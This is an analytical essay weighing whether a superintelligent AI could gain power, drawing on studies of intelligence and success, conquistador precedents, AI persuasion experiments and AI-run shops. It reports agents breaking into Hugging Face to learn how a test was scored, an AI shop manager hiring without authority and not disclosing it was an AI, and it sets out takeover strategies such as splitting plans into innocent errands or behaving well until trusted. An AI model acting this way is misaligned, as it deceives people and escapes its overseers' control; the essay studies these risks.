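Binding is also only an early step towards a medicine. Kasanmascheff points out in *OpenAI* that a protein can attach to its target without changing what the target does. Some scientists suspect that the models partly reproduce their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, a summary of a report in Nature. OpenAI answers that for one new structure, its model proposed two sequences that differed in 44 places, and both showed signs of binding.

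Drugs take longest because researchers have to find out what they do to people. Covid-19 vaccines show how little of that time may go into design. Moderna and American government scientists settled on the sequence for their vaccine within days of Chinese researchers publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. Regulators authorised it that December. The months in between went mostly into manufacturing and trials. In one trial, with about 30,000 volunteers, researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch the disease.

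That was much faster than usual. Governments paid for manufacturing before the results were in, and companies overlapped stages they normally complete one at a time, so much of the usual delay comes from money and organisation. But a perfect designer could have saved only the first few days, unless regulators had trusted its predictions enough to shorten the trials. AI could help more by avoiding failures. Roughly nine out of ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, and a model that identified half of the failures in advance would save companies years of wasted work.

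### Automated laboratories

AI systems have also begun to run experiments. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced in February 2026 that GPT-5 had autonomously designed and run 36,000 biological experiments, according to Asia Times' *Humanity isn’t ready for AI’s biological threat*. Kelly wrote that AIs would have to be "embodied in the world" to be useful, and a model connected to a robotic laboratory partly meets that requirement.

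*Who's working on it* explains that a model trained on published work can find connections people have missed, but depends on data that human scientists chose to collect. Letting the model propose an experiment, see the result and try again is an important step because it can then test whether one thing causes another, instead of only finding that they occur together.

How much time automation saves depends on how much of each round the experiment itself takes. Suppose a reaction takes a day and people need another week to analyse the results and prepare the next round. If software and robots did the week's work almost instantly, the laboratory could complete eight rounds in the time that one used to take. Further gains would require a faster reaction or fewer rounds. If the experiment itself took a year, saving the week would shorten each round by only about 2%.

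Research on AI has a similar limit, although its experiments run on computers. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast as a human, which would give 900 times as much thinking. The researchers expected that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold the copies back, but that the copies could probably learn much more from each experiment. The self-improvement loop that the AI Futures Project predicts would therefore also have to wait for test results, though more chips would speed up these experiments and would not speed up a study of ageing.

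### What a superintelligence would still have to wait for

Better thinking most reduces the number of experiments needed when scientists already have a lot of relevant data or a reliable theory. It helps least when the outcome is slow to appear, as with ageing or a drug's long-term side effects, or when scientists must first build a large instrument such as a collider. Designing new forms of life in a week looks unlikely, because GPT-6.2 could not predict which of its small proteins would attach to a target, and a whole organism contains thousands of interacting proteins. A superintelligence would predict much better than GPT-6.2, but it would start with the same gaps in the data.

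Drug trials are a poor guide to how long a hostile AI would need for experiments. Trials take years largely because doctors want to be sure that a treatment is safe and effective for many different people. An AI that only needed a working machine could accept a design that failed nine times out of ten, provided attempts were cheap and nobody stopped it. With automated laboratories, experiments might take it months instead of the decades human researchers would need, though nobody has good evidence for a particular figure.

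During that time the AI would need laboratories, materials and money, all of which belong to people who might notice what it was doing. Yudkowsky and Soares's case does not depend on a quick technological breakthrough. Their nanotechnology supplement says that the takeover story in their book deliberately leaves out a general ability to build things atom by atom, because they think a superintelligence would win without it. Without such a breakthrough, a superintelligence would have to gain power in a world that people still run, using abilities such as persuasion and planning that humans also have to a lesser degree.

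## Whether intelligence brings power among people and nations

People already differ in how well they reason and plan, so researchers can check whether better thinkers end up with more power. Patel answers that "the physicists are not running the world". The best data come from Sweden, where the armed forces tested nearly every man at about age 18 for decades. Researchers can match the scores to what the men did later.

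### Chief executives

In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer followed 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The military had given the men a written test of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed each recruit and scored his "noncognitive ability", which covers traits such as persistence, initiative, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

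The table shows how the median head of a large company, one with more than $1.3 billion in assets, compared with the population:

| Measure | Share of the population below him |
|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 83% |
| Noncognitive ability | 92% |
| Height | 74% |
| All three combined | 95% |
| Pay | 99.9% |

About one man in six therefore had a higher cognitive score than the median chief executive of a large company. These chief executives earned about 12 times as much as the population, and the three traits together explained only about a tenth of the difference. Still, men in the top 4% for cognitive ability made up 17% of large-company chief executives, about four times their share of all men.

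Adams and his co-authors used Swedish data to estimate how much each trait helped a man become a chief executive. Noncognitive ability got 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. For companies, these results don't support Patel's guess that extreme power might correlate even less with intelligence than with height.

Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues think part of the explanation is that many clever people don't want to run large companies. That can't be all of it, because about 18,000 men with a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive were already pursuing careers in management. They outnumbered large-company chief executives by more than 100 to one.

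### Mayors and members of parliament

Politics gives a similar result. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, linked the same military tests to records of everyone who stood for municipal or national office in Sweden between 1982 and 2010. Average scores rose with each step up the ladder, from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on the cognitive test, and members of parliament 0.84. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, equal to 15 points on an IQ scale.)

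Elected politicians also outscored their own brothers, and that gap was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population. The politicians' fathers had incomes close to a cross-section of the country. Rich families giving their sons both a good education and a political career therefore can't fully explain the pattern. Something about the individual mattered, though brothers differ in many ways besides test scores.

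The study has no separate category for physicists. Doctors had the highest cognitive scores of any group, followed by academic economists and political scientists, who had some of the lowest leadership scores. Mayors scored a little lower than both groups on the cognitive test but higher on leadership, which fits Patel's picture and Lee's wartime scientists.

The cognitive and leadership scores are not fully independent, because only men with at least a mid-range cognitive score had the leadership interview, and the psychologist saw that score beforehand. The Swedish studies are also more informative about an AI that is brilliant at science and ordinary at everything else than about a superintelligence, which would be better at politics too.

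### The top of the income scale

Researchers disagree about whether ability keeps rising with pay among the highest earners. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) studied 59,000 Swedish men and found a strong overall link between ability and wages. But above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. One explanation, quoted by the University of Amsterdam (2023), is that luck and social background probably play a major role.

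A few weeks later the economist Marko Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts and found no plateau. The link got steeper towards the top, and 29% of the best-paid 1% had the highest possible test grade. Terviö called the note very preliminary and could not explain why the results differed between two such similar countries. The very highest wages in his data were capped, but the cap should have made the link look weaker at the top, so it does not explain the difference.

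Neither result suggests that ability reliably makes individuals rich. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, cites a very rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. That is too little to buy control of a government. Wealth may depend on ability even less than income does. In a 2007 study of Americans born around 1960, Jay Zagorsky found that IQ predicted income but had no detectable relationship with wealth once he allowed for other factors.

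### Why the cleverest seldom rule

Brilliant rulers could be rare even if brilliance is useful for gaining power. Suppose, for illustration, that ability and power both follow a bell curve and that the correlation between them is 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A person among the most powerful one in a million is at least 4.75 standard deviations above average in power.

Now take someone 4 standard deviations above average in ability, a level that about one person in 30,000 reaches. Such people are on average 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in power. They vary around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95. The gap they still have to cover is therefore:

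(4.75 − 1.2) ÷ 0.95 ≈ 3.7 standard deviations

The chance of being that far above one's expected level is about 1 in 10,000. The same calculation for other levels of ability gives:

| Ability, in standard deviations above average | Chance of being among the most powerful one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 2 | 1 in 150,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 |

The very clever person will almost certainly never be powerful, but has a hundred times the chance of someone picked at random. In a country of 100 million, about 3,200 people would be at least this clever, and on average fewer than one of them would be among the 100 most powerful. Those 100 would have an average IQ of about 122, which is high but not remarkable. Someone who looked only at them would see very few geniuses and might miss how much ability had helped.

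The result depends on the assumed correlation of 0.3. In the Swedish data that Dal Bó and his co-authors used, cognitive scores had a correlation of only 0.17 with a measure of earning power, although that measure deliberately removes the effects of education and type of work. At 0.17, the person's chance falls to about 1 in 56,000, still 18 times the base rate. The result also depends on the assumed bell curves. The example exaggerates the value of extreme ability if the Swedish plateau is real and power behaves like pay, and understates that value if Finland is more typical.

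### Nations

Patel thinks comparing individuals misses the main effect of intelligence. He borrows from the economist Garett Jones, whose 2015 book *Hive Mind* argues that a nation's average IQ matters far more to its people's prosperity than their own IQs do. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine. He died poor, but having many people like him helped his country build railways, factories and an empire.

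Jones's explanation is that much of the benefit of intelligence goes to other people. Groups with higher scores save more, which gives everyone more capital to work with. They also cooperate more. Jones reviewed decades of experiments in which American students repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average entrance-test score.

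The national figures are much less reliable than the experiments. Most comparisons rely on lists compiled by the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, who often used small or unrepresentative samples and filled gaps with figures from neighbouring countries. Their figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a Spanish home for people with developmental disabilities. They put the average IQ for sub-Saharan Africa below 70, but Jelte Wicherts and two colleagues reviewed the available studies in 2010 and got about 82. In 2020 the European Human Behaviour and Evolution Association advised researchers not to use Lynn and Vanhanen's data.

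Better data would still leave the direction of cause uncertain. Better schooling, nutrition and health raise test scores, and rich countries have all three. Average scores in many countries rose by several points a decade during the twentieth century, as those countries got richer. The strong correlation between national scores and national success could largely reflect wealth raising scores. Jones's claim that intelligence has large benefits for other people is more plausible than his estimate of how large they are.

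### What people inherit

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans dominate the planet because they learn from one another and accumulate what they learn over generations, and that individual brainpower contributes much less.

One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people, who lived there, gave them fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers then prepared nardoo themselves but missed steps that make it safe. They wasted away while eating plenty of it, and died. They were not stupid and had a strong reason to work out a safe method, but the Yandruwandha had taken generations to develop theirs.

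Henrich also uses a 2007 study by Esther Herrmann and colleagues that compared two-and-a-half-year-old children with chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but did far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. Defenders of intelligence can fairly reply that learning from others is itself a mental skill, that it was enough to give humans power over other species, and that Henrich has therefore identified which kind of intelligence mattered.

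Grace applies the same idea to AI. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an ordinary modern American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob has more power because he inherits other people's discoveries and can trade with millions of strangers. Someone twice as clever as Bob earns somewhat more and buys a larger share of the same technology, but doesn't get technology that is twice as good.

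Grace says forecasters are therefore wrong to expect a system slightly smarter than a person to invent what only a society could. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though they included John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century.

This argument is persuasive about one system of roughly human ability. It is less reassuring about a system that has read most of what people have written, because such a system starts with much of what Bob inherited. Grace accepts this and guesses that AI will be better than people at absorbing knowledge and at coordinating. AI would still lack what people learn by watching and doing, and would have only the rights and roles that people chose to give it.

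### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

A few times in history, tiny groups have taken over much larger societies. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), who later founded the AI Futures Project, describes three cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. He says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, lost control of the capital, and came back in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies who resented Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor at a meeting and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean from rivals who sometimes had more cannons.

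Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and then left. He attributes the rest to the conquistadors' skill in strategy and diplomacy, such as knowing which promises they could safely break. An AI with a similar advantage in cunning over its opponents might not need miraculous technology either, he argues.

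Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox swept through Mexico during Cortés's campaign, and an epidemic had probably killed the Inca ruler whose death started the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo at first added that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew this after reading three long histories. His best evidence is Afonso, who had no plague to help him.

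But Afonso is also the least impressive conqueror of the three. He wanted ports rather than empires, and his attack on Aden in 1513 failed, so Portugal never closed the Red Sea to its competitors. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans had no general military superiority in this period. He says they gained supremacy at sea because the land-based powers of Asia mostly didn't care to fight over it. If so, Afonso succeeded by taking control of seas that neighbouring powers hardly defended.

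The evidence from local allies is less clear. They made up about 99% of the army that took the Aztec capital, so other Mexicans arguably defeated the Aztecs. But Cortés arrived as a stranger and recruited them within two years, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with them and ruled both the allies and the Aztecs. This is a counterexample to the sceptics' premise that a newcomer cannot gather resources quickly enough to matter, though Cortés started with some advantages that a rogue AI would lack, including soldiers and a claim to speak for a distant king.

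The historian Alistair Hennessy points out that the centralised Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly, while nomadic and forest peoples stayed unconquered for centuries. Capturing an emperor is useful only where millions of people are used to obeying one. Modern states are centralised too, but they have rules for replacing a kidnapped president, and their officials would probably stop following that president's orders.

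The conquistadors' advantage also may not have been intelligence. Kokotajlo himself says they had experience that their opponents lacked. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century. This is the kind of inherited knowledge Henrich describes. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might give an AI the same benefits as experience, but we cannot test that with these cases, because few people think the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs.

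### Whether the human evidence applies to AI

All this evidence concerns people, who have similar brains. If AI systems come to differ from humans far more than humans differ from one another, the weak relationship between intelligence and power among humans may be a poor guide to AI. In the bell-curve example, even a correlation of 0.3 would give someone about 16 standard deviations above average in ability an even chance of being among the most powerful one in a million. No person has come close to that level, so nobody knows whether the relationship would continue, flatten or become steeper.

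Grace doubts that humans are as alike as this reply assumes. In chess, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart on the standard rating scale. The gap between an amateur and a player who moves at random is estimated at 400 to 2,800 points. If other skills are similar, humans already cover a large part of the range of ability, and comparing them can show what a big difference in ability does. But the second estimate is too wide to support a firm conclusion, and machines can play chess far better than the best human.

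Grace also notes that elephants do not rule gnats, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major political force. She sees no reason to assume that an advantage in intelligence will eventually beat an advantage in money, allies and social standing. The elephant example is weak, since elephants would gain nothing from ruling gnats. Mensa is a better example, but its members mostly joined to meet each other, not to gain power. The Swedish studies have the same limitation, because they include many people who did not want power. An AI that consistently sought power might gain more of it than an equally able person who preferred to work as a doctor.

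However, every man in those studies could own property, sign a contract and stand for election. The studies measure how much ability helps people with these rights, so they don't estimate how much it would help an AI without them.

Copying changes the comparison between AIs and humans more than raw ability does. A reader who replied to Patel argued that thousands of nearly identical copies pursuing one goal would resemble a collective, not a person. The copies could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's understanding of people, without having to recruit people with different talents and keep them together, as human groups must. If there were as many copies as Karnofsky imagines, Grace's point about the Manhattan Project would no longer be a reason to feel safe, because the AI workforce would be the size of a society.

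But besides clever citizens, a nation has land, taxes and an army, and its people keep most of what they produce. Grace expects companies to sell the work of AI systems and keep the money, which would leave the systems themselves with nothing to save or invest. They would be in Trevithick's position. By the group-level argument, countries and firms with the most AI would then become much more powerful than those without it. To gain that power themselves, the AI systems would have to control some of what they produced.

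## What AI has already done through people and machines

AI systems own none of what they produce, but they already change people's opinions, manage shops, post jobs and direct drivers. These cases test whether a digital system can have physical effects through intermediaries. In nearly all of them, a person or company supplied the money and legal standing, so they are better evidence about what an AI can get done than about what it could keep if its owner objected.

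### Changing people's minds

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. At the time, researchers had mostly compared AI with ordinary people.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported much larger experiments later in 2025, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 AI models. Each person rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the model for about nine minutes. Compared with a control group, models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, and models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. For one model, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month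 later.

Some of the results count against the idea that a far more capable system would be irresistibly persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, and giving it personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average. Training a small model to pick its most persuasive replies did more, raising its effect from about 6 points to 9. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

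*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots tried to persuade voters about the 2024 American presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects on opposing voters in Canada and Poland were closer to 10 points. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month. However, participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot and, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, knew it would try to persuade them.

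Neither study compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did so in 18,978 conversations, and gave the humans strong reasons to do well. The best could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a control group, and how much further the AI moved them:

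| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at each point in their own conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

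The AI's advantage came from volume. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with 12 when slowed, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Writing a lot quickly is a less mysterious ability than the mastery of human psychology that Bostrom imagined. It is also easy to reproduce, because every copy of a model generates text equally fast.

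The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An AI seeking lasting support would therefore have to keep talking to people, so its access to them might matter more than its persuasive skill.

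### Getting people to act

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured whether AI could get people to act, which requires more of them than agreeing with a statement. They recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models encourage them to sign real petitions, using their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

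Factual argument was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. AI may therefore be better at mobilising sympathisers than at converting opponents, which fits Karnofsky's idea of AI companions building a small political movement among their users.

The comparison with professional canvassers also measured donations. The canvassers' firm had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. When the researchers offered another chance to donate four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either.

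These results make Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction less likely to hold, but they don't refute it. Professionals fell well short of the limit of what a text conversation can achieve, and nothing in the experiments suggests that this limit drops to human level when the stakes rise. However, giving away a few pence or signing a petition one agrees with is not acting against one's own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind, noting that people often give to charity voluntarily. A takeover would need people to risk their jobs or their freedom, and no ethics committee would let researchers try to persuade volunteers to do that.

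Even if the prediction comes true, an AI that was only as persuasive as a skilled fraudster, but could hold thousands of conversations at once, would be a serious problem. Human fraudsters regularly persuade people to act against their own interests, and Americans reported losing more than $13 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to the FBI.

These experiments also don't refute Lee's view that persuasion works better face to face and between people who know each other, because everyone in them was a stranger communicating by text. Using text put the canvassers at a disadvantage, since much of their experience was in talking to people in person.

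### Running a shop

An AI would need money to hire people. In early 2025 Anthropic tested whether its model Claude could earn some by letting it run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top. Claude chose what to sell, set prices and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, stocked the shop.

An AI model running a shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It told people to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It bought tungsten cubes because an employee had asked for one as a joke, and sold them for less than they cost. When someone pointed out that 99% of its customers qualified for its employee discount, it agreed to end its discounts but brought them back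 within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better software and extra machines in New York and London. Loss-making weeks mostly disappeared. One of the most useful changes was a rule requiring the model to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic's staff said they had rediscovered that bureaucracy matters. Adding a second AI as chief executive helped much less, because it ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

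The system remained easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until an employee told it that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, it offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire and the wage was below California's minimum. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal then tested the system in their newsroom and persuaded it to give away its entire stock.

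Andon Labs then opened a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026 and put an AI agent called Luna in charge, with $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, describes how Luna found painters online, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. Luna also interviewed job applicants and did not always tell them that it was an AI.

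Defenders of the takeover argument say an AI could take these steps, and they worked. But a human company, Andon Labs, signed the lease, employs the staff and obtained the permits, the obstacle Lee expected to stop an AI from building a factory.

The first dismissal shows how Luna and people divided the work. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

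Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, half of it for the $7,500 monthly rent. It predicted a profit within three months, which its founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September, Luna had $60,000 left. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon and reported that its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignored its instructions to check the back room to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended.

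Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an AI agent called Mona, which hired staff and negotiated supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026) repeats the story in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* and adds that the baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for the agent's strangest purchases.

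These businesses probably understate what AI can earn. In August Luna was running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is older and weaker than the best models at the end of 2026. An AI trying to raise money would also do better to sell programming, where it is strongest, than to run a shop. The best models can already complete a large share of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. The AI would still need a bank account and a customer willing to pay it.

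### Hiring people by the task

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs that need a human body, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a building. Soon after the launch, Mehta and Deshkumar counted 303 listings in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), while the site reported 539,000 registered workers. That is nearly 1,800 workers for each listing, although some listings were for hundreds of people. The median payment was $25 a person. The site marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those had no record of anyone filling the job.

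Most of the employers seem to be human. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 requests for work that were on the market at the end of May:

| Who posted the request, according to the site | Requests |
|---|---|
| A human | 676 |
| An AI agent or bot | 72 |
| Other | 31 |

The 72 requests from agents or bots came from only 20 account names. Of all 779 requests, about half involved doing something in the physical world, and requesters had cancelled 404.

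These labels are unreliable and may hide some of the AI employers. In February, about a third of the listings came through connections designed for software, and the site labelled them all human. But people can use those connections too, so nobody knows how many agents were acting on their own. The other marketplaces of this kind were almost empty. When YeckehZaare checked two in August, one had no open listings and the other had four.

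In *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*, Parolari (2026) describes a worker in Budapest who received $70 to spend two hours holding up a sign announcing that an AI had hired them. The employer was in fact a Hungarian artist, who had arranged the job as a performance. Other workers told El País that they had received hardly any offers or had trouble getting paid.

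Karnofsky's argument depends on people being willing to work for an AI, and hundreds of thousands have at least signed up to do so. The site lacks employers, but that could change quickly if companies gave their agents budgets for physical errands. An agent with money doesn't need a special website anyway. Luna found its painters through an ordinary directory.

This evidence is less relevant to the kind of work Lee had in mind. A person who photographs a shopfront for $25 doesn't need to know why anyone wants the picture, so an AI could hide its purpose by splitting a plan into small errands. The work of Lee's arms factory would be much harder to split up, because it needs skilled people in one place for months.

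### Computers, vehicles and robots

An AI can also act by breaking into computers that other people own. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack and seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. This is the clearest case so far of AI systems coordinating on something their developer had not approved, though they seem to have sought information rather than property.

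People using AI agents have also attacked computers more often. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in these attacks from September. The agency considered them faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than new. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them, so the harm they do depends largely on how many organisations follow it.

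Software has directed people's physical work for years without hacking into anything. In large warehouses, it directs workers to their next shelf and records how long they take. Navigation apps choose routes for hundreds of millions of drivers, few of whom ask the reason for each turn. So people will follow a machine's instructions all day, even when they don't know the overall plan.

People follow instructions from software because the instructions are useful or because an employer requires it, and either reason can disappear. In January 2018 the town of Leonia, New Jersey, closed about 60 streets to outside traffic at busy times, because apps were sending commuters through them to reach a bridge. A court later threw out the first version of the rule, but the town had shown that it did not have to accept the routes the apps suggested. A warehouse worker has less freedom to refuse, but only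 because the company using the software can dismiss them. Luna could not dismiss the clerk who ignored it unless Andon Labs agreed.

With robots, an AI would not need a willing human worker. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. They count drones and driverless cars as robots. Many robots of the same model may share a security flaw, so an attacker who found it could give them all new instructions at once. The attacker might be a government, a criminal group or an AI that had escaped human control.

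Engineers fixed the damage after the attack on Ukraine's grid. Recovering from a similar attack could be harder if robots had taken over much of the repair work, because there might be too few trained people left to do it.

The RAND paper describes a possibility and doesn't estimate how likely it is. An accident in July 2024 gives some idea of how much physical activity a single software update can disrupt within hours. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. But crashing computers is much easier than making them do something useful for an attacker, and technicians got most of them running again within days, many by hand.

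The same difference applies to robots. Someone who seized a fleet of delivery vehicles could cause harm immediately, but to keep using them they would need fuel or electricity, spare parts and somewhere to store the vehicles, while the owners and the police tried to get them back. Vermeer and colleagues recommend building robots for specialised tasks, setting minimum security standards and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. They admit that most such restrictions would have an economic cost. These restrictions resemble Lee's proposal to keep AI away from weapons and infrastructure, and would face the same commercial pressure.

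### When somebody objects

Almost nobody was trying to stop the systems in these examples. Participants in the persuasion experiments were paid to listen, and Andon Labs wanted its shop to succeed. There is therefore good evidence that AI can reach people and machines, but no example of an AI keeping control of physical resources against determined opposition.

The limited evidence suggests that AI copes poorly with people who work against it. Anthropic employees and Wall Street Journal reporters tried to outwit an AI shopkeeper and succeeded using only chat messages. Anthropic attributes much of this to training the model to be helpful, which made it behave like a friend who wants to be nice. A hostile system might not have that weakness, but its developer could cut off its computing power and its bank could freeze its account.

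An AI would convincingly demonstrate control if it paid for its own computing from its own income and kept operating after its developer tried to shut it down. Luna could not cover the cost of its computing even with free use of someone else's lease and legal identity. This failure is good evidence about the systems people have tried so far, but much weaker evidence about more capable ones. It would be no evidence about an AI that followed Karnofsky's strategy of behaving well until people trusted it with more.

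People may extend that trust before any AI has earned it. In September 2026, while its shop was still losing money, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent it says can run any company. Customers put the agent in charge of a business and give it access to the company's email, phone and bank account.

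## How long AI will depend on human labour

In every shop and café that AI has run so far, people did the physical work and could have refused. This power to refuse gives humans some protection for as long as AI needs their labour. In January 2026 Cotra proposed a test of this dependence called self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that could keep copying themselves if all humans died. She thinks such systems might exist within five years and are more likely than not to exist within ten.

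The test measures where people have put AI to work as well as what AI can do. An AI able to run a power station would still fail the test if nobody had given it robots there. Cotra doubts this would cause a delay of more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chip designers already automate their own work as fast as they can. But the test also covers mines and electricity grids, which are much more heavily regulated and slower to change than software companies.

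### What AI would have to run by itself

The AI would first have to take over repairs. Cooling pumps, fans and power supplies fail all the time in a large data centre, and technicians replace them. Robots would have to do that work there and in every other facility the AI relied on, including the workshops that repaired the robots.

Supplying electricity requires fuel deliveries, spare parts, and crews to clear fallen trees from power lines. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and a buyer may wait years for one.

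The chips that run AI also wear out, and AI Impacts estimates that they last about five to seven years. Cotra says AI systems could at first make room for more copies by writing more efficient code, but would eventually run out of improvements and need new hardware. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Most of the plants that use these machines to make AI processors are in Taiwan.

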